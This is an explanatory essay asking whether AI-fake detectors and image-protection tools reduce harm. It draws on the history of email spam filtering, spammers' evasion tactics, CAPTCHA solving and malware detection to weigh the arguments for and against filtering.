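# Do AI-fake detectors and image-protection tools reduce harm, or repeat the spam arms race?

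## The tools, the harms and how to tell whether harm has fallen

AI-fake detectors and image-protection tools are two technical remedies for abuse involving AI-generated images, video and audio. A detector, or detection classifier, is a program trained on fake and genuine examples to score how likely an item is to be AI-generated. An image-protection tool acts earlier, by adding a protective perturbation to a photograph or artwork. This is a small, computed change meant to stop AI models from learning from the picture or editing it.

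AI fakes are usually called deepfakes. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) defines a deepfake as media that AI materially helped to make and that is realistic enough to create a credible false impression about who did what, when or where. The definition includes face swaps and cloned voices, but not cropped or colour-corrected photographs.

Email providers and antivirus companies have used detectors since the 1990s against opponents who change their methods when a defence starts to work. Their experience bears on whether AI-fake detectors and image-protection tools can keep harm down, or only reduce it until opponents find a way around them.

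### A platform's scanner and a photographer's shield

YouTube's likeness detection tool scans uploads for AI-generated content showing a user's face and alerts the user to possible matches. To enrol, the user sends YouTube a government-issued identity document and a short video of their face. The user reviews each match and may ask for its removal, but YouTube warns in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that "detection does not guarantee removal", because it protects parody and satire. The company also expects the tool to miss some fakes, especially heavily manipulated or low-resolution ones, according to TechRadar's *YouTube declares war on deepfakes with new tool*. YouTube first offered the tool to creators and extended it in March 2026 to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists.

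The other remedy is for people to alter their own photographs before posting them. Researchers at Monash University and the Australian Federal Police are developing Silverer, a program that does this. Offenders often take an existing AI model and fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on a handful of a victim's photographs. Silverer adds a faint pattern to each photograph so that the model learns to reproduce the pattern instead of the victim. The resulting fakes should be blurred, distorted or unrecognisable. Silverer was still a prototype when the Australian Federal Police published *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*, in which police commander Rob Nelson compared such tools to speed bumps and said that ways of avoiding them tend to appear soon after.

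Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, make a stronger claim for a related technique. *New research could block AI learning from your online content* (2025) offers a mathematical guarantee that a model cannot learn more than a set amount from a protected image, even when an attacker adapts. The researchers also suggest that a platform could protect every upload automatically. So far they have validated the method only in the laboratory.

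### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector outputs a score. For example, it might give a video 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the platform acts, and an action, such as blocking the item, showing it to fewer people or labelling it. The detector, threshold and action together make a filter.

Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine videos score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.3, the filter flags all three fakes and one genuine video. Its detection rate, the share of fakes it flags, is 100%. Its false positive rate, the share of genuine items it flags, is 33%. With the threshold raised to 0.65, the filter flags no genuine videos but misses one fake, so the detection rate drops to 67% and the false positive rate to zero. Neither rate means much without the other, since a filter that flags everything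 has a 100% detection rate.

To grade the detector without choosing a particular threshold, researchers often use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots one rate against the other. It equals the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item. The six videos make nine pairs of one fake and one genuine video, and the fake scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

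A detector with a good AUC can still be a bad filter when fakes are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million uploaded videos are fake. A filter that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos would flag 950 fakes and 9,990 genuine videos, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

Both rates also depend on the material the testers use. In July 2026, Meta launched an image generator that puts a watermark, or hidden signal, in each image, and a tool to read it. *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a test by Reuters reporters. The tool recognised all 40 of the generator's images they tried, but only 55% after they cropped the images to a half or a third of their size. A watermark reader is simpler than a trained detector, but the results of both depend on test conditions.

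### Who gets hurt, and how

Four kinds of harm account for most of the concern: sexual deepfakes, impersonation fraud, political deception and the imitation of an artist's style.

Sexual deepfakes show a real person in a sexual image that the person never agreed to. They are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, a term that also covers real pictures shared without consent. UNICEF (2026) reported that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. The figure comes from household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 by UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports on a survey by RMIT University researchers of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. In that survey, 7% had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse,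 and almost 87% of the victims reported effects on their health, relationships, work or finances.

Studies differ on whether men or women are targeted more often, most likely because they measured different things. In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported such abuse, though women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. Adelaide University researchers also found that Australian boys were targeted more often than girls when AI was involved, as reported in Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026). In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, however, Shultz (2026) searched 160 websites for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union and found results linking 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography. RMIT's definition included threats to release an image, which may never become public, whereas Shultz could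 find only what a search engine had indexed.

Shultz's categories are also broad enough to include pages that place a politician's portrait beside a link to a "nudifier", an app that makes a clothed person appear naked. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a companion audit of the European Parliament, linked 50 members to deepfake pornography but found manipulated images online of eight, all women.

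Impersonation fraud takes money from people who believe they are dealing with someone they trust. For example, a parent may hear a cloned voice of their child in distress, or an investor may watch a fake celebrity recommend a scheme. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints of AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, out of nearly $21 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related sum, according to AARP, and investment scams made up $632 million of it. The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But much impersonation needs no AI. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, put losses from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier, at $3 billion,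 more than three times the losses from all scams with a recorded AI element.

Political deception harms voters who act on a false belief and politicians whose words or deeds are faked. TikTok launched its own likeness tool worldwide in November 2026, ahead of elections in Italy, France and Greece, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). Gazis and colleagues describe an indirect harm called the "liar's dividend", in which a public figure can dismiss an authentic recording as fake because everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. A detector's false positives would make that excuse easier.

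Style imitation hurts artists. Someone trains a model on an illustrator's pictures and then produces new ones in the same style without paying the illustrator. The artist may lose commissions, but there is seldom a police complaint or a bank record to count, so this harm is the hardest of the four to measure. Artists can use two free protection programs, Glaze and Nightshade. A photographer who tried both for Fstoppers found that they left visible marks and ran too slowly for large batches.

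Fraud and political deception work only if the audience believes the fake, so an accurate warning label can defeat them. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even when every viewer knows it is false, and a buyer of imitation art may know that a machine made it. In those two cases, correct detection achieves little unless somebody acts on it.

### An identity for harm

A simple identity separates the ways in which any of these harms can rise or fall:

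**harm = attempts × share that gets through × damage per success**

Filters reduce the share of attempts that succeed, and so do protective perturbations when they spoil a fake as it is being made. Cutting off an abuser's income should reduce the number of attempts. Removing fakes quickly and helping victims reduce the damage from each success.

The other terms change while a defender works on one of them. Suppose scammers send one million messages, all of which arrive and do $1 of damage each on average, for a total harm of $1 million. A filter that blocks 99% lets 10,000 through and cuts harm to $10,000. If the scammers then send 100 million messages, one million arrive and harm returns to $1 million, even though the filter still has a 99% detection rate and its operator can truthfully report that it blocked 99 million messages.

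A filter with detection rate *D* loses its whole benefit when attempts grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *D*), which is 2 for a 50% filter and 1,000 for a 99.9% filter. Whether abusers can afford that many attempts depends on what each one costs them. If a message costs a thousandth of a cent, a 99% filter raises the cost of each delivered message to a tenth of a cent, which hardly matters to someone who earns ten cents from it. If an attempt takes $5 of a skilled caller's time, the same filter raises the cost of each success from $5 to $500, and many callers would give up.

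The share of fakes that gets through also depends on enrollment and removal decisions, as well as on the detector. If one in ten of the people abusers target had enrolled in a likeness tool, and the tool caught 90% of the fakes of those people, it would catch 9% of all fakes, and fewer would be removed if some removal requests were refused. False positives harm legitimate users but do not appear in the identity, so they need to be counted separately. An average can also mislead where damage is uneven, as when a single copy of an image reaches everyone the victim knows.

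### Displacement and temporary falls

Displacement occurs when a defence moves abuse to another channel or another victim without preventing it. If fraudsters lose 1,000 victims on one platform and find 700 elsewhere, the platform can report 1,000 fewer victims, although the total has fallen by only 300.

Spam offers possible examples of displacement. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) traces spam from email to instant messaging in 1997, search engines in 1998, product reviews in 2005 and mobile messages in 2007. Ferrara also observes that spammers can escape strict laws by moving to countries with looser ones. The spread to new channels does not by itself prove displacement, because spammers were still sending billions of emails a day and each new medium was an opportunity in its own right.

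Evidence from the market for sexual deepfakes is similarly ambiguous. According to Shultz, the market became less visible after several large public collections, including MrDeepFakes, were taken down or seized. Over roughly the same period, daily activity nearly tripled on a 4chan board where users commissioned deepfakes, until that board closed too. The timing is consistent with users moving to the board, though nobody has shown that the same people moved. Shultz also reports that the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized eight domains, which ended the exposure of 19 parliamentarians on those sites. Checking only those domains would show complete success, but we would have to search everywhere else to learn whether the 19 were better off. Protection tools raise the same problem, since an offender who cannot use one person's photographs can target someone who never used the tool.

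Harm can also fall everywhere but only temporarily. Abusers take time to adapt their methods to a defence, so a measurement taken soon after launch overstates its benefit. Sometimes they need little time. Reuters defeated Meta's watermark reader on nearly half the images in the week of the launch, just by cropping them. A convincing claim of lasting benefit therefore needs a count of harm across channels and victims, taken after abusers have had both time and reason to respond.

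### Why email is the comparison

Email is one of the few technologies with a record long enough for such a count. The first known spam dates from 1978, when the Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a computer to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ferrara describes the decades since as a continuous arms race, in which providers keep their methods secret because spammers would exploit them. He nevertheless judges the large providers' filters nearly perfect. Researchers have measured how much spam criminals sent, how much reached inboxes and what the senders earned, so others can check claims about email against outcomes. The parallel is limited because the recipient of spam usually wants the filter to work, while people who seek out sexual deepfakes do not.

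Informed people draw five different lessons from this history. Supporters of filtering hold that constantly retrained detectors, backed by large providers, brought email spam under control and can do the same for fakes. Sceptics answer that every filter provokes a new evasion, so defenders must keep working harder without a lasting gain. Developers of protective perturbations want to act before an abuser has usable material, by altering images before people share them. Advocates of provenance want to verify where a message or image came from instead of relying on whether it looks fake. A fifth group would target the payments, hosting and tools that abusers cannot easily replace.

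Four questions divide them. Do detectors work on kinds of fakes they weren't trained on? Once one side has acted, who can still adapt? Does blocking most copies of a fake prevent most of the harm? And do the companies that could filter fakes have a reason to?

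## The case that filtering brought email spam under control

Spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007, yet ordinary users saw little of the increase. In 2007, researchers who had built filters for Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, judged that only a small fraction of spam still reached users and that most now found it merely annoying. The researchers were partly assessing their own work. They also conceded that spammers kept finding new methods and that inboxes would fill with spam again if filter developers stopped improving their software.

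As spam grew from 10% to 80% of email, the number of spam messages per legitimate one rose 36-fold, from one for every nine to four for every one. A filter would have to catch about 97% of spam at the higher level just to leave users with as much per legitimate message as they would have had in 1998 without a filter. Supporters of filtering argue that good filters do much better than this, and that they have continued to do so because their operators constantly retrain them.

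### How a filter learns from labelled mail

A crude filter blocks any message containing a word from a manually compiled list. In 1998, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues proposed in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* that a program build the filter automatically. People first sort a sample of mail into spam and legitimate messages. The program counts how many messages of each kind contain each word and uses the counts to estimate the probability that a new message is spam. The simplest version of this method is called naive Bayes.

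Suppose people have labelled 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones, and the program has counted three words:

| Word | Spam containing it | Legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 200 of 500 (40%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | 8 to 1 |
| money | 150 of 500 (30%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | 6 to 1 |
| meeting | 5 of 500 (1%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 1 to 20 |

A new message arrives that reads "free money meeting". The program multiplies the three percentages for spam, then does the same for legitimate mail:

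- spam: 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.0012
- legitimate: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0005

Half the labelled mail was spam, so the program starts with even odds. The probability that the message is spam is 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.0005), or about 71%. Without the word "meeting", it would have been 98%. If 80% of incoming mail were spam instead of half, the program would multiply the spam figure by 0.8 and the legitimate figure by 0.2, and the probability for the three-word message would rise to 91%.

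The method is called naive because it treats each word as independent evidence. In real spam, "free" and "money" often appear together, so multiplying their probabilities counts some of the same evidence twice and pushes the program's estimate too close to certainty. Programmers also add a small amount to every word count, because a word that had never appeared in spam would otherwise make the whole spam product zero, however suspicious the rest of the message.

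The filter also needs a threshold for blocking messages. Sahami and colleagues wanted it to reflect how bad each kind of mistake is, since losing a job offer is much worse than deleting an advertisement by hand. If losing one legitimate message is as bad as receiving 99 spam messages, the filter should block a message only when the probability of spam is above 99%, so it would deliver even the "free money" message.

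Other researchers later confirmed in an experiment that naive Bayes was accurate and found it much better than a keyword filter. But they thought it needed further safeguards against losing legitimate mail before anyone could rely on it.

### Better weights and more layers

Naive Bayes can also work by addition. Each word's weight is the logarithm of its ratio in the table: about 2.1 for "free", 1.8 for "money" and −3.0 for "meeting". The total is 0.9, which converts back to the same 71%. Logistic regression, which Hotmail's developers adopted later, also adds weights, but it sets them all together so that the scores fit the labelled mail as well as possible. If "free" and "money" usually appear in the same messages, logistic regression might reduce their weights to 1.5 and 1.2. The total would then be −0.3 and the probability 43%.

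According to Microsoft's researchers, logistic regression and similar methods could halve the amount of spam that escaped naive Bayes. By 2007 they could train a new filter on more than a million messages in about an hour. One of the researchers cut spam by a further 20% or more by training one filter to pick out the difficult messages and a second on only those messages.

Another type of filter borrowed its method from file compression. A compression program shrinks text by exploiting patterns it has seen before, so a program trained on spam will shrink a new spam message more than one trained on legitimate mail. The filter compresses each message with both programs and classifies it according to which one shrinks it more. Because the filter works on the raw stream of characters, it handles disguised words well. It beat the established learning methods in some tests, which surprised researchers.

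Providers have always looked at more than the wording of messages. Many also use similarity matching, which compares each new message with known spam. Some of the known spam comes from trap accounts, addresses that no legitimate sender has reason to write to. A spammer who finds one message that a learned filter accepts could send it to hundreds of millions of people if that filter were the only defense. Matching forces the spammer to vary every copy, and each version must also get past the learned filter.

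Blocklists work even earlier. A blocklist is a shared list of senders or servers whose messages a provider refuses, often identified by IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. A spammer can reword a message endlessly but has to send it from somewhere. Refusing a message on arrival takes little computing and leaves less for the more careful filters to examine. Blocklists sometimes stop legitimate mail, because an honest business may inherit an address that a spammer used or share one with a spammer. Spammers can also change addresses, so the lists need frequent updates.

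Sender authentication lets a receiving server check that a message came from the domain it names, which helps filters identify trustworthy senders.

### Why the filter has to keep learning

Microsoft built its first filter from mail that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, then left the filter unchanged for many months. That worked for a while because spam changed slowly and words such as "free", "money" and "sex" remained good clues. Once many providers had filters, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add.

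Hotmail responded by collecting labels continuously. By 2007 it was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day whether a message sent to them was spam. Their answers gave the filter current examples. Because the messages were chosen for them, the volunteers also labelled legitimate mail, which people rarely report. Large providers could learn of a new spam campaign from some of their users and quickly protect the rest.

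The best outside evidence from this period comes from TREC, a programme supported by the US government in which research groups test software on common data. Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo ran its spam track. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) describes tests of filters from nine groups. Each filter received messages in date order, scored each one, and was given the correct answer to learn from before receiving the next one.

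To find out whether spam had become harder to recognise, Cormack went back to people whose mail the TREC spam track had used the year before. For one of them, "Mr X", the earlier messages dated from 2003 and 2004. Cormack sampled X's mail from October 2005 to April 2006, matching the earlier number of messages and proportion of spam. The best and median filters both improved on the previous year's results, whereas they should have done worse if spammers had been winning. Cormack concluded that "spammers have not defeated content-based filters", but was more tentative in the official overview, *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, noting that nobody had yet compared the two years in detail. Further TREC tests of old and new filters on old and new mail also found no material difference by age.

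Mr X was receiving about 50% more spam than before, but Cormack removed the excess to make the samples comparable. The test therefore measured how hard each message was to classify and did not account for the growing number of messages. Spammers also hadn't written these messages to beat the filters being tested, whereas those facing Hotmail's live filter sometimes adapted to a new technique within a week.

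The filters in this test also kept learning, because an ideal user corrected them after every message. Cormack ran a second version to imitate people who read their mail every few days. Corrections arrived late, typically after the filter had judged another 500 to 1,000 messages. Most filters did worse, though a few did slightly better on Mr X's mail. For the filter that came first on the English mail, the AUC fell from 0.9995 to 0.9983, which is still excellent but means about three times as many ranking errors.

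Microsoft's researchers likewise found that filters trained on recent spam performed much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old. This is consistent with the finding that newer spam was no harder to catch. Spam kept changing without becoming more difficult overall, so filters stayed effective only if they were regularly updated.

Malicious email still changes often. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Retraining has also become more automatic. Google trained a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, on phishing, malware and spam. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reports that the model reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day as before.

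### How much spam there is now, and how much gets through

Spam is still a large part of the world's email. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* puts its average share at 44.99% in 2025, down 2.28 percentage points from 2024, with a peak of 52.87% in November. Kaspersky sells email filtering and bases the figure on its own data. It defines spam broadly, as email that can include scams, phishing and malware as well as unwanted advertising (Kaspersky, 2026). Google once put the share for Gmail at 50% to 70%, according to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*.

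These numbers are all well below the 80% of 2007, but they come from different organisations that measured different mail, so they support only a rough claim that spam's share has fallen. Attackers also still use email. The number of malicious attachments that Kaspersky blocked rose by 15% in 2025, to more than 144 million.

Outside testers have measured the share of spam that reaches inboxes for some products. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports a test by Virus Bulletin, a publication that regularly compares security products. Over 16 days in May 2026, Virus Bulletin sent the products being tested 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones in real time. Eight of the ten commercial products caught between 99.898% and 99.988% of the spam and blocked none of the legitimate messages.

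| Product | Spam caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy (best result) | 99.988% | 0 of 1,177 |
| Bluepex (eighth) | 99.898% | 0 of 1,177 |
| Zoho Mail | 99.385% | 0 of 1,177 |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.960% | 2 of 1,177 |
| Rspamd (open source) | 68.013% | 39 of 1,177 |

In late 2025 the security company Bitdefender's product caught 99.992% of spam with no false positives. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025) records that the product had by then held the higher level of certification for ten years without a break. Under the 2026 rules, that level requires a product to catch at least 99.5% of spam without blocking any ordinary legitimate message. Spammers had time and reason to adapt over those ten years, so the record is more persuasive than a single good test, which could be luck or could come just before spammers found a way through.

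There are three reasons to discount the results a little. Half of the products in the 2026 test are missing because vendors may keep their results private, and those with poor results have more reason to do so. The sample of legitimate mail is also small. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate message in 400 would still have about a 5% chance of handling all 1,177 correctly. Finally, the spam came from three organisations that supply it in bulk, so it may include few messages that criminals tailored to a particular victim. Răileanu and Luca highlight some of the most deceptive examples, which arrived through legitimate business services and kept the malicious content outside the email.

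Even so, a good filter makes a large difference to users. Suppose 450 of 1,000 incoming messages are spam, which is close to Kaspersky's average. A filter that catches 99.9% of the spam lets through less than one message on average, so the user sees about one spam message for every 1,200 legitimate ones. With the open-source version of Rspamd, at the rate measured in the test, 144 spam messages would get through and make up about a fifth of the inbox. Well-maintained filters have brought spam under control, but anyone with a weak one still has a serious spam problem. *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) argues that the advantages of scale in fighting spam helped concentrate email among a few providers.

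The public mostly has to rely on those large providers' own claims about their filtering. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* states that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. Google has an interest in reporting a high figure and does not explain there how it counts the messages it misses. If both numbers are right, Gmail blocks about 14 billion messages a day and lets up to 14 million through.

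Google has also said that its language model blocks 20% more spam than before, and that 35% fewer scams reached inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Better filtering alone can't easily explain the 20% increase, because the filter already caught 99.9% of spam. Google may have been receiving more spam, or may have started to count more borderline messages as spam. The scam figure is more useful because it measures what reached users.

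Some organisations run another company's filter on top of Microsoft's own, Defender. Microsoft (2026) measured how much these extra filters added between February and April 2026, and found an average improvement of 0.28% in catching spam and 0.13% in catching malicious messages. The improvement for bulk advertising was much larger, at almost 17%. Microsoft sells Defender and designed the comparison, so it had an incentive to find that customers need little else. The small gain for spam could also mean either that Defender leaves almost no spam to catch or that both filters miss the same messages.

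Defender also removes messages after delivery, once new information shows that they are dangerous. Microsoft says that its share of these late removals averaged 96% over the same three months, up from 71% in the previous quarter. Removing a message after delivery can still prevent harm if users have not yet acted on it.

### The same idea applied to deepfakes

Supporters of AI-fake detection conclude from the history of email spam that developers should keep replacing their detectors, because any one detector will go out of date, as Microsoft's first spam filter did. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a system that does this, built by their company, BitMind, which offers deepfake detection as a service. They argue that developers usually train a detector once on a fixed collection of fakes, and that new image and video generators then appear faster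 than anyone updates the collection. Their system uses an open competition to produce new fakes and new detectors at the same time.

The competition runs on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. It has three kinds of participant:

- **Generative miners** run current image and video generators and produce fakes on request.
- **Validators** send them prompts, then check that each result matches its prompt and inspect its provenance record, the signed information in a file about what made it.
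- **Discriminative miners** submit detectors, which compete to tell the fakes from genuine material.

BitMind in effect pays people to do what spammers do, so that detectors are trained on new tricks, ideally before criminals use them. A generative miner earns an additional, delayed reward that depends on how often its fakes fool the current detectors, so it can earn more by using a newly released generator, or an unusual setting on an old one, before the detectors have learned to recognise the results. The validators refresh the set of challenges about every four hours. A detector that did well last month will stop earning money if it cannot detect what the generative miners are making now.

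The detectors sit a periodic examination on fresh fakes from the competition, public test collections and a private set that the entrants cannot study. Two numbers, each adjusted so that 1 is best, determine the grade. One, *M*, measures how well the detector's verdicts agree with the truth. The other, *B*, measures whether its probabilities are accurate, so that a detector loses marks for being 99% sure and wrong. The formula is:

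**score = (*M*^1.2 × *B*^1.8)^(1/3)**

Because the formula multiplies *M* and *B*, a high value for one cannot fully make up for a low value for the other. A detector with an *M* of 0.9 and a *B* of 0.5 would score 0.63, while one with 0.8 on both would score 0.8. The larger exponent gives accurate probabilities more weight than correct verdicts. Accurate probabilities are useful to a platform that has to choose a threshold, for the same reason that Sahami and colleagues wanted a spam filter to output a probability.

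The best detector in each round wins the whole reward for its category, and BitMind trains it further and extends it to build its commercial product. The image detector combines three networks from winning entries with a fourth that BitMind added. Each network had learned to interpret images in a different way before it was trained to spot fakes, and the system averages their outputs. The designers hope the others will catch a fake that one network misses, much as a similarity match may catch a spam message that a learned filter misses. Separate detectors handle video, including one for human faces.

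BitMind tests a dated snapshot of the system and releases it to customers, and that version stays fixed until the next snapshot. Miyachi and Uys claim that each snapshot starts with training data that is days old instead of years old. How well the product copes with new fakes therefore depends on how often BitMind releases a snapshot and how quickly the competition moves.

The system also has to get its labels differently from an email provider. Hotmail could ask its users what was spam because they usually knew. People who see a convincing deepfake often do not know it is one, so their reports would be a poor guide. BitMind avoids this problem by paying participants to produce fakes, so it knows from the start that they are fake. But this means the detectors train on what those participants choose to submit. A criminal who develops a private method has no reason to enter it in the competition,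 so the detectors will not be trained on anything like it until a participant produces something similar.

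## The case that every filter provokes a new evasion

Whenever developers improved their spam filters, spammers changed their methods and the developers had to respond again. Sceptics of filtering expect the same pattern with AI-fake detectors, because the abuser has the easier job. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues argue in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that arms races in computer security usually favour the attacker, who only has to produce new examples, while the defender has to recognise them.

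### How spammers answered each filter

Early machine-learning spam filters relied heavily on a few telling words, so spammers disguised those words. Some broke "free" into pieces with invisible formatting code. Others replaced a letter with a numeric code that email programs turn back into the letter. The recipient still saw "free", but the filter missed it because processing complicated formatting in every message would have taken too much computing power.

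Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) give Hotmail's figures for both tricks. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail used numeric codes. Legitimate senders rarely encode ordinary letters, so the codes were a good sign of spam. Spammers dropped the trick shortly after Hotmail and others began to look for it, and by 2004 its share was 0%. Breaking up words was harder to detect because there were so many ways to do it, and its share rose from 7% to 15%. At most 12% of spam used either trick in 2003, and at least 15% did in 2004. These are shares of spam sent, so they show how quickly spammers adapted but not how much more spam reached inboxes.

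Spammers also padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. In the earlier naive Bayes example, adding "meeting" to "free money" cut the probability of spam from 98% to 71%. Adding a second, equally typical word would cut it to 11%.

Spammers varied the text of each copy to defeat similarity matching. They also put the sales pitch in a picture and surrounded it with random, harmless text, which defeated both matching and learned filters. Software that reads text in pictures was then too slow for email servers. At first the messages linked to pictures on websites. When many providers blocked linked pictures, spammers put the pictures inside the messages. When filter developers began to match the pictures, spammers made each one slightly different or cut it into pieces that the recipient's email program reassembled.

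Blocklists reject mail based on the sending address rather than the content, so spammers had to keep changing addresses. Most lists were updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it was listed, then switched to another. Others rented botnets, networks of infected computers whose owners usually didn't know their machines were sending spam. At least one botnet operator charged $3 per computer per month, so a thousand new addresses would have cost $3,000 a month.

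### Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs

Email providers also tried to stop spammers from opening accounts in bulk. They used CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people can solve but software cannot easily, such as pictures of distorted letters. CAPTCHAs reverse the usual roles, since the website makes new puzzles and the spammer has to recognise what they show.

Websites largely won against CAPTCHA-solving software. Motoyama's team paid $540 for a popular forum-spamming program and found that its October 2008 version could solve the standard CAPTCHAs on several major types of message board. The boards' developers changed their puzzles, and by June 2010 the program could solve the standard CAPTCHA of only one type. Another program, written to defeat the widely used reCaptcha service, solved 18% of its late-2009 puzzles, while people solved 75% to 90%. By late January 2010, reCaptcha had changed its puzzles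 again.

Spammers then paid people to solve the puzzles. In September 2006 a security researcher estimated the going rate at about $10 per thousand. By 2010 some services charged as little as $1 per thousand, because they recruited workers in the countries with the lowest wages. Software could hardly compete at that price. The owner of one solving service had tried it and called it "a big waste of time". Motoyama and colleagues considered a solver that cost $10,000 to develop and worked 30% of the time. If workers cost 50 cents per thousand puzzles, the software would have to solve 20 million, in more than 65 million attempts, before it became cheaper. A website would probably change its puzzles long before then.

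At $1 per thousand solved, a CAPTCHA adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of an account. If a spammer can send 100 messages before the provider closes the account, that adds a thousandth of a cent per message. Krebs on Security (2012), a security news site, concluded that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective against automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), a blog post on the research, is less dismissive. It describes CAPTCHAs as a cheap source of friction that becomes less efficient over time but reduces the need for defences that cost more and annoy legitimate users. Both judgements fit the prices, because a tenth of a cent deters few people except those who expect to earn less than that from an account.

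### False votes that a message is not spam

Spammers have also attacked the retraining that supporters of filtering rely on. Webmail providers let users mark a message as spam or rescue it from the junk folder, and use those votes to improve their filters. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. The false votes trained the filter to treat spam as legitimate and let the spammers' servers keep sending for longer.

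The researchers grouped accounts that voted in similar ways and found 1.1 million that spammers had probably hijacked. Their method had a false positive rate of 0.17% and was nearly ten times as effective as existing ways of grouping hijacked accounts. In a similar case, Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued a Connecticut spammer whom it accused of using phony accounts to mark messages as "not spam". He had settled an earlier Microsoft lawsuit by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop sending spam to Hotmail users.

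Hotmail's volunteers were probably harder to exploit, because Hotmail chose which messages they labelled. A spammer could not simply direct thousands of false votes at one campaign. That protection required Hotmail to run a separate labelling scheme.

### Malware and the proof that no detector is perfect

Antivirus developers had the same problem with programs. Early scanners searched files for signatures, fragments of code from known viruses. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) gave the example of a scanner that looks for the line "1234567". It will catch a virus that begins with that line, but an author who knows this can change the line. Cohen also described a virus that adds random, harmless instructions to each new copy of itself, so that no two copies need look the same. Later malware authors used packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that its real code appears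 only when it runs. A scanner can treat packing as suspicious, but this causes false positives because some honest developers pack their software too.

Cohen also proved that no program can identify every virus without making mistakes. Suppose someone had a perfect detector, which could determine whether any program would infect others. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, infects other programs if the detector classifies it as harmless, and infects nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist.

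This proof shows only that any virus detector must be wrong about some program, which need not be one that any criminal would write. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, points out that a detector could still be right nearly all of the time, so sceptics are wrong when they sometimes cite the proof as showing that detection is hopeless. Cohen himself noted that a suitable scanner can catch any particular virus, though any particular scanner can also miss some virus.

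Cohen and Evans disagree about watching what a program does instead of inspecting its code. Cohen thought this faced the same barrier, because a virus uses the same computer services as legitimate software, and the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on what triggered it. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that interrupts harmful actions could not be perfect. He thinks the difficulty is defining harmful behaviour precisely enough to stop it without also stopping useful programs. They are partly answering different questions, since Cohen wanted to know whether a program is a virus, while a monitor only has to block a harmful action when the program attempts it.

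Computer makers have also restricted which programs can run. With code signing, a developer attaches a cryptographic signature to a program, and the computer can warn about or block programs without a valid one. A restricted app store goes further, because a phone will normally install only apps the store has approved. Both measures can block unfamiliar programs, even harmless ones, so neither has to recognise every piece of malware. This avoids Cohen's problem but burdens some honest developers. Criminals can still steal signing keys or get a malicious app past the store's reviewers.

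The evidence that behaviour monitoring, code signing or app stores individually reduced infections is circumstantial, although security specialists often credit them with doing so. These defences spread alongside automatic security updates, and phones differ from older computers in many other ways. Part of any decline in infections may also reflect criminals moving to fraud that needs no infected computer, such as business email compromise.

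### Filtering as a game

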